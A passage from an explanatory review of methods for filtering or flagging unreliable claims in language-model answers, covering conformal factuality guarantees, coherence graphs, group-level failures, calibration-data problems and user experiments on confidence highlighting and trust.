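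- "False" means whatever the labels say it means. Mohri and Hashimoto, for example, counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as errors.

An allowance of 20% means that up to one filtered passage in five may contain errors. The guarantee doesn't limit how many errors those passages contain, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the claims are true. Stricter allowances need more data. With nine labelled passages, an allowance of 5% would require the tenth smallest of nine values, which doesn't exist, so the program would have to delete every claim. A usable threshold at 5% requires at least 19 labelled passages.

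The probability is also an average over possible sets of labelled passages, but an operator has only one. With nine passages, there is about a 20% chance that the resulting threshold leaves fewer than 70% of future passages error-free. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, which used about 25 passages to set the threshold and 25 to test it, the measured rate had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across random splits. Some of that spread comes from the small test sets, and larger samples would reduce it.

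### How much text the filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 biography prompts, 50 real Google queries and 50 MATH problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. Each claim's score was the number of times it appeared in five other sampled answers, and GPT-4's stated confidence broke ties.

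Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share of error-free answers stayed close to the target. The cost depended on how accurate the answers were to begin with:

| Task | Error-free answers before filtering | Error-free answers after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Google queries | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
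| MATH | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

At an allowance of 20%, the filter removed around half of the claims from most biographies, not only the hard ones. The remaining text could contain little detail. For example, GPT-4 had described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore's party, his opposition to Russian policy and his work as a historian. The filtered version states only that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia, born in 1848, who died in 1933.

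Requiring every claim to be true is a strict standard. After half the claims in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies were deleted, 90% of the remaining claims were true. At that rate, a biography with 12 claims would be error-free only 28% of the time, assuming errors are independent. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried requiring only a given fraction of the claims to be true, but found little benefit.

### Keeping a claim only with the claims it rests on

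Filtering claims one by one can remove a claim that later ones depend on. In a problem about points on a line, GPT-4 found two expressions for the slope and set them equal. The filter deleted the second expression but kept the equation that used it, so a reader could no longer see why the equation held, even though every remaining step was true.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, require more. An answer is coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o first draws a graph showing which claims rest on which others. The program then removes low-scoring claims, together with any claim that has lost part of its support. Here is how this works for four invented steps and a threshold of 0.60:

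| Step | Rests on | Confidence | Filtered one by one | Filtered with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the question | 0.90 | kept | kept |
| B | A | 0.50 | deleted | deleted |
| C | B | 0.80 | kept | deleted |
| D | A | 0.70 | kept | kept |

The program sets its threshold on these supported groups of claims, using the same conformal rule as before. Deleting unsupported claims after ordinary filtering would also give coherent answers, but it would often remove more text than the target requires.

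The graph can also improve the scores. One version averages a step's own confidence with the median confidence of all the steps that follow from it. This assumes that a step is more credible if the model is confident about the steps it derived from that one. Step B would then score (0.50 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.65, and at the same threshold all four steps would stay.

On GPT-4's MATH answers from the 2024 study, this approach made 90% of the filtered answers coherently factual while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Filtering claims one by one missed its target under the stricter definition. With a 10% error allowance, both methods left a correct final answer in 64% of the error-free answers, so the added coherence did not make the answers less complete.

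Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered answers back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. The original error rate was 28%.

| Error allowance when filtering | Error rate after one-by-one filtering | Error rate after graph filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% | 11% |
| 15% | 19% | 14% |

A coherent partial solution seems to be a better starting point than a list of isolated true steps, but the evidence comes from a small sample. On FELM, a set of verbal reasoning problems, the method sometimes missed its target, perhaps because the graphs were wrong or because nobody had labelled the filtered answers directly.

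Coherent factuality doesn't suit every kind of text. When the team tried it on biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops, because facts such as a person's birthplace and profession don't follow from each other. The method is more promising for explanations and for reports that argue towards a conclusion. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) extends it to science problems by checking each step as the model writes it and trying another path when a step fails the check. This approach reached 50.1% accuracy on a physics benchmark, barely above the 49.8% the paper lists for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

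### Groups for which the guarantee fails

The guarantee is an average over prompts. Suppose 90% of requests concern famous people and 10% concern obscure ones. If the filter leaves 94% of the famous people's biographies error-free but only 54% of the obscure people's, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90. The system meets a 90% target, but 46% of its biographies of obscure people still contain at least one error.

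In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) studied GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people. With a single threshold, the failure rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages were rarely viewed. The claim scores predicted truth so weakly that, in the main test, the team counted a biography as a success if it kept no more than three false claims.

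Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied biographies of 8,541 people written by Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They compared results across 77 overlapping groups, defined by attributes such as sex and by pairs of attributes. The standard method met its target almost exactly overall, but in some settings it missed the target by up to 10 percentage points on average across the groups.

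Calibration of single claims was also good overall but poor for some groups. Liu and Wu adjusted Llama 2's agreement scores by fitting a logistic curve to labelled claims. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy, taken as the square root of their squared-error measure, was then about 1.5 percentage points overall but 24 points in the worst group. Adding group membership to the fit reduced the worst gap to about 8 points. The gap in the worst of 77 groups is partly due to chance, but the average gap across groups also fell, from about 8 points to 3.

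One of Liu and Wu's repairs for conformal filtering starts with the same threshold for every group. It then repeatedly finds the group that misses the target by the most, taking group size into account, and resets that group's threshold. This reduced the errors within groups, though by less than the corresponding repair did for calibration.

Cherian and colleagues instead let the threshold depend on features of the prompt. They fit it by quantile regression, which penalizes thresholds that are too low more heavily than thresholds that are too high (nine times as heavily when the allowed error rate is 10%). The fitted threshold was stricter for people whose pages had few views and looser for those whose pages had many, and the success rate was close to the target in every band of page views.

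Such repairs extend the guarantee only to groups or features chosen in advance. No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual prompt without strong assumptions about the data. A biography of Ellin might be unusually unreliable even if the guarantee holds for biographies of women or of Norwegians as a group.

### Promising less in order to keep more

To meet a 90% guarantee, the standard filter can delete almost an entire answer, as it did when Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. Their alternative lowers the stated probability for each prompt until the answer is likely to keep at least 70% of its claims. For the vaccine question, the stated probability was 63%, and almost all of the text remained.

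Across their medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and agreed well with the observed rates. The reader gets a fuller answer with a fair estimate of the chance that it contains no false claims, but a 63% chance is not very reassuring for a medical answer. The labels also came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which compared the claims with reference answers that were often written by language models.

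Better scores reduce this trade-off. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible under the guarantee. At a fixed 90% level, the average share of medical claims kept rose from 24% to 39%.

*IntroConformal* (2026), which concerns models that describe images, limits the expected share of false claims among those kept, rather than the chance that any false claim remains. This target is closer to what an average confidence measures, and it suits a reader who can tolerate an occasional error in a long text. With a 10% limit, for example, every ten-claim description could still contain one false claim.

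### Changed prompts and wrong labels

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the labelled examples don't match the system in use. They set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers by small open models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, particularly at strict levels and on maths problems. Some entailment-based scores still met the target with one model, but they kept far fewer true claims, and the result didn't extend to other models.

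In a harsher test, the team replaced some of the true claims in the answers with plausible falsehoods written by GPT-5-nano. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply, as expected, because this change deliberately breaks the exchangeability assumption. Adding enough falsehoods to the calibration data brought the share back up to the target, but left many more answers empty.

The standard measure counts empty answers as error-free. Suppose a filter empties 40 of 100 answers, leaves 50 with only true claims and misses errors in the other 10. The success rate is 90% by the standard measure, but only 50/60, or 83%, among non-empty answers. Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of non-empty answers and the success rate among them. They also found that scores from a small entailment model, which compares claims with a reference document, matched or beat scores from much larger language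 models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) shows more clearly what the conformal correction adds. The study used 25 labelled examples to set thresholds for a system that flags bad citations for review, aiming to catch 90% of the bad citations. An ordinary quantile caught 85%, while the conformal rule caught 92%, which matches the expected rate of ⌈26 × 0.9⌉ / 26 = 24/26. With about 200 examples, the difference disappeared. When the bad citations in use differed from those in the calibration set, the guarantee failed until the team recalibrated on the new kind, and people then had to review more citations.

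Recalibration requires fresh labels, which aren't always available. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) reviews other remedies from the wider literature. One gives more weight to the labelled examples that resemble the new prompts, which requires a good estimate of how the mix of prompts has changed. Another keeps adjusting the threshold as new outcomes arrive, so someone must still check at least some of the answers.

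A checker that labels false claims as true can set the threshold too low. Suppose it makes this mistake with the false claim that scored 0.75 in the eighth of the nine calibration passages, and the next-highest-scoring false claim in that passage scored 0.20. The passage's recorded value drops to 0.20, the threshold (the eighth smallest value) becomes 0.60, and the filter keeps the false claim about Paris in Ellin's biography. If the checker instead labels true claims as false, the threshold can only rise or stay the same, so the guarantee still holds, but the filter deletes more than it needs to. The first kind of error is a realistic concern, since the ChatGPT-based checker in the FActScore study mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims.

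The final rewriting step can also break the guarantee. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that filtered answers are often incomplete, and that a language model asked to make them fluent may invent new claims. It proposes calibrating how the model samples its answer instead, so that the text is complete from the start. An operator who uses filtering can reduce the risk from invented claims by showing readers the list of claims that passed the filter beside the rewritten text, as Mohri and Hashimoto suggest.

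## Confidence indicators for readers: what experiments found

Filtering removes doubtful claims before anyone reads them. A program can instead keep everything and mark the claims that need checking. Ellin's correct birth year then stays in the text, but the marks help only if readers understand them and use them to catch more errors.

### Which words to mark

Fadeeva and colleagues match each claim to its words, then highlight the words of every claim on the unreliable side of a threshold, which they choose using validation data. If a word belongs to several claims, they leave it unmarked when any of those claims is reliable. In Ellin's second sentence, for example, "born" helps to express both her birthplace (0.85) and her birth year (0.40), so a threshold between those two scores would highlight only "in 1911".

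| Threshold | Marked text in bold | False claims missed | True claims marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | She was born in Bergen in 1911, studied sculpture in Paris and **won the national arts prize in 1952**. | 1 (Paris) | 0 |
| 0.75 | She was born in Bergen **in 1911**, **studied sculpture in Paris** and **won the national arts prize in 1952**. | 0 | 1 (birth year) |

The higher threshold catches both errors but marks 13 of the sentence's 19 words. Which threshold is better depends on the reader. If the confidences are calibrated and a check always reveals the truth, checking a claim is worthwhile when:

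confidence < 1 − (cost of a check / cost of a missed error)

A threshold of 0.75 suits someone who considers missing an error four times as bad as having to check a claim, while 0.30 suits someone who considers it only about 1.4 times as bad.

Leaving shared words unmarked keeps the marks short, but it can hide a false relation. Suppose the splitter produces the claims "Ellin studied sculpture" (0.90), "Ellin was in Paris" (0.90) and "Ellin studied sculpture in Paris" (0.40). Every word of the doubtful claim also belongs to a reliable one, so nothing gets a mark. Marking all the words of any doubtful claim would avoid this, but it would also mark "born" and cast doubt on Ellin's birthplace.

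### Colours, numbers or hedged wording

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, had 30 programmers correct AI-written code with some tokens highlighted, then showed them other designs. Almost all disliked a version that gave exact probabilities when they pointed at a token. Several liked darker shading for less certain tokens, because it told them where to look first. The programmers also disliked a single score for the whole program, because it didn't help them find the error. Too many highlights were also a problem, and one programmer dismissed a dense set of them as noise.

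In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), 104 employees of a technology company compared six ways of showing factuality scores in prose. These readers preferred colour on every phrase, whereas the programmers mostly wanted marks only on likely problems. The researchers made up the scores by hand, so the study tested only the displays.

Hedged wording can show uncertainty without colours or numbers, but its effect on readers depends on the exact phrase. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. Models trained to hedge in words may therefore affect readers differently depending on the phrase they use, even when the doubt expressed is the same.

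### Indicators for a whole answer

The largest recent study, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026), combined interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with people in the United States who regularly used AI tools. In the experiment, each indicator appeared below an answer and applied to the whole answer, so the results can't show whether marking individual claims helps readers find errors.

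The eight people interviewed, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

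For the Ellin biography, "67%" could therefore mean that about four of the six claims are true, or that there is a 67% chance that all six are. Giving each claim its own number would remove this ambiguity. One interviewee similarly suggested putting the parts that need checking in bold.

In the survey of 1,000 adults, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, 77% said so for legal matters, and 42% for games and entertainment. About 95% said they checked some answers but not all. They most often looked for more information online, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common checks.

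In the experiment, each of 5,151 adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block would accelerate, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The answer was either correct or wrong. One wrong answer advised watering the snake plant every day.

Some people saw no indicator. The others saw one of these:

- a small label giving high or low confidence
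- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

People rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was correct, and then rated it again. The confidence indicator was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Before learning this, people rated accuracy only slightly higher for answers with a high-confidence indicator than for those with a low one (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale). Their ratings for correct and wrong answers differed by about the same amount.

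The indicator's format had little effect. Small labels produced the most initial trust and percentages the least, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. The difference between the two was about an eighth of a standard deviation, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator.

Once people knew whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust or their impression of the chatbot. Correctness itself had a very large effect, of almost two standard deviations.

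After a mistake, average trust fell by 0.57 points if the indicator had shown high confidence and by 0.41 if it had shown low confidence. Warren and colleagues think that people judge confident mistakes especially harshly. But high-confidence indicators had produced better first impressions, so part of the larger fall may just be the loss of that advantage.

Readers gave medical answers lower ratings for trust and accuracy regardless of the indicator. Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence indicators had less effect on medical questions, but in their analysis of accuracy ratings, the effect of confidence did not differ significantly between topics.

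The participants looked at a static image and had no decision to make, so the experiment measured their opinions and did not test whether they would have caught an error.

### Marks inside the text can raise or lower trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested highlighting within answers as part of an experiment with 4,927 US adults. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews and covered nine topics, including gun control, vaccines and inflation. Some versions used orange to highlight text in which the model had low confidence, and others also used green for high-confidence text.

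Both versions lowered people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, compared with the same answers without highlights. People also clicked less and spent less time on the answers, so there is no sign that lower trust led to more checking. The result also does not show whether the lower trust was deserved, because that depends on whether the highlighted statements were false.

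Other highlights have raised trust. In the 2024 comparison of six displays, all six increased average trust relative to plain text. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) used highlights to link an answer to supporting facts in the question rather than to show uncertainty. With these highlights, people with limited time recognized correct answers better but also tended to accept wrong ones. A display that changes how much people trust a text is an improvement only if it helps them distinguish true statements from false ones.

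### Catching errors

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two kinds of highlight on the same code. One marked tokens with low probability, and the other marked tokens that people were likely to edit, based on six other programmers' corrections of that code. The 30 participants, all employees of one technology company, each completed three tasks with a ten-minute limit on each.

| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
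|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Highlighting likely edits saved people time compared with highlighting low-probability tokens, and they added less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability tokens did not help on any measure. Those highlights often fell on correct code, such as the name of a new variable, where many names were possible.

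The highlights for likely edits were a best case, since they were based on corrections people had already made to the same code. Participants kept 35% of the tokens highlighted this way, compared with 54% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. They kept 74% of low-probability tokens when these were highlighted and 77% when they were not, so participants didn't simply edit whatever was highlighted.

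Villavicencio and colleagues found a similar problem with token probabilities in prose. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers by GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step in a diagram, or words shaded by token probability. Everyone could follow links and search the web before answering yes or no.

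People who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty information. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the model was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). These changes cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve. Some participants found the shading useful, while others called it visual noise.

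People who saw the diagram searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% without uncertainty scores, and followed fewer links. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. The three displays differed in how they estimated uncertainty as well as in design, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of marking smaller pieces of text.

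Highlighting has worked better when a decision depended on a few facts. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, studied people who used a language model to research cars. In the first experiment, people often relied on the model's mistakes. In the second, some users saw colour-coded highlights based on confidence, which helped them spot incorrect information substantially more often and make more accurate decisions. Most other measures did not change. In this kind of task, a single wrong measurement can lead to the wrong choice, so marking it is directly useful.

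Greater caution can also cause people to reject good answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested uncertainty highlighting on law school admission questions and numerical estimates. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, people relied less on wrong answers but rejected more correct ones.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people use limited checking time on long answers. Their system lists doubtful passages in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests a way to check it. Eighteen people had to make five checks on each of two texts, using this system for one and, for the other, a simpler display that labelled the estimated support for each sentence as low, medium or high.

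| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on text without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand, out of seven | 5.6 | 3.9 |

People wasted fewer checks, finished sooner and found the task easier. They also made more correct judgements, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Several features changed at once, so the gains can't all be attributed to marking smaller passages, and nobody worked with unmarked text for comparison.

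The U-Lens marks were also unusually accurate. Errors appeared in 92% of the passages people inspected with U-Lens, compared with 50% of those they inspected with the sentence labels. At the error rates in the earlier example of a text with 100 entities, fewer than half of an entity probe's flags would be correct, so people using that detector would waste many more checks.

### Does unmarked text gain undeserved trust?

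Unmarked claims deserve somewhat more trust than the text as a whole if the scores are any good. With a threshold of 0.30, four of Ellin's five unmarked claims are true, compared with four of all six claims. But the false claim about Paris is also unmarked, and a reader could easily take the absence of a mark to mean someone had checked it.

*SpanUQ* (2026) warns about this misunderstanding, particularly for errors that a model repeats in every sample. The paper argues this without testing it experimentally, but people in other studies describe behaving this way. Several of the programmers said they took unmarked code to be correct. One U-Lens user said of an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six of the 18 participants worried that following the marks would fragment their reading and weaken their grasp of the whole answer. Another said the marks could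 create extra work because he felt he had to check whether the system had missed something.

The effect of confidence indicators on people's behavior is less clear. In the coding experiment, participants kept 87% of unmarked tokens when likely edits were highlighted, compared with 79% of all tokens when nothing was highlighted. The higher rate may not reflect reduced scrutiny, because the unmarked tokens were mostly ones that earlier programmers had also left unchanged.

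The published averages allow a rough comparison of the same tokens. The highlights covered about 23% of the code, and people without highlights kept 53.5% of the tokens in that part. They must therefore have kept this share of the rest:

(0.793 − 0.23 × 0.535) / 0.77 ≈ 0.87

That matches the figure with highlights, so marking some tokens doesn't seem to have made people edit the others less. However, editing is only a rough measure of scrutiny, and different people worked on different tasks in each condition.

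One coding task came closer to a direct test, because fixing the only highlighted character made the code pass all its tests but left an unmarked error in a special case. Three of nine people with that highlight submitted code with the error, compared with two of eleven who had no highlights. These numbers are too small to show an effect. The three submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, and the two after 7.5.

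A stronger test would place the same errors in the unmarked parts of a highlighted text and in a version without highlights, then compare how many errors people catch in each. Until there is better evidence, designers can at least warn readers that unmarked text may contain errors. Marking high-confidence claims in green adds another risk, because false claims that the model repeats consistently would also be marked green. In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted answers with both green and orange highlights more than answers with only orange ones.
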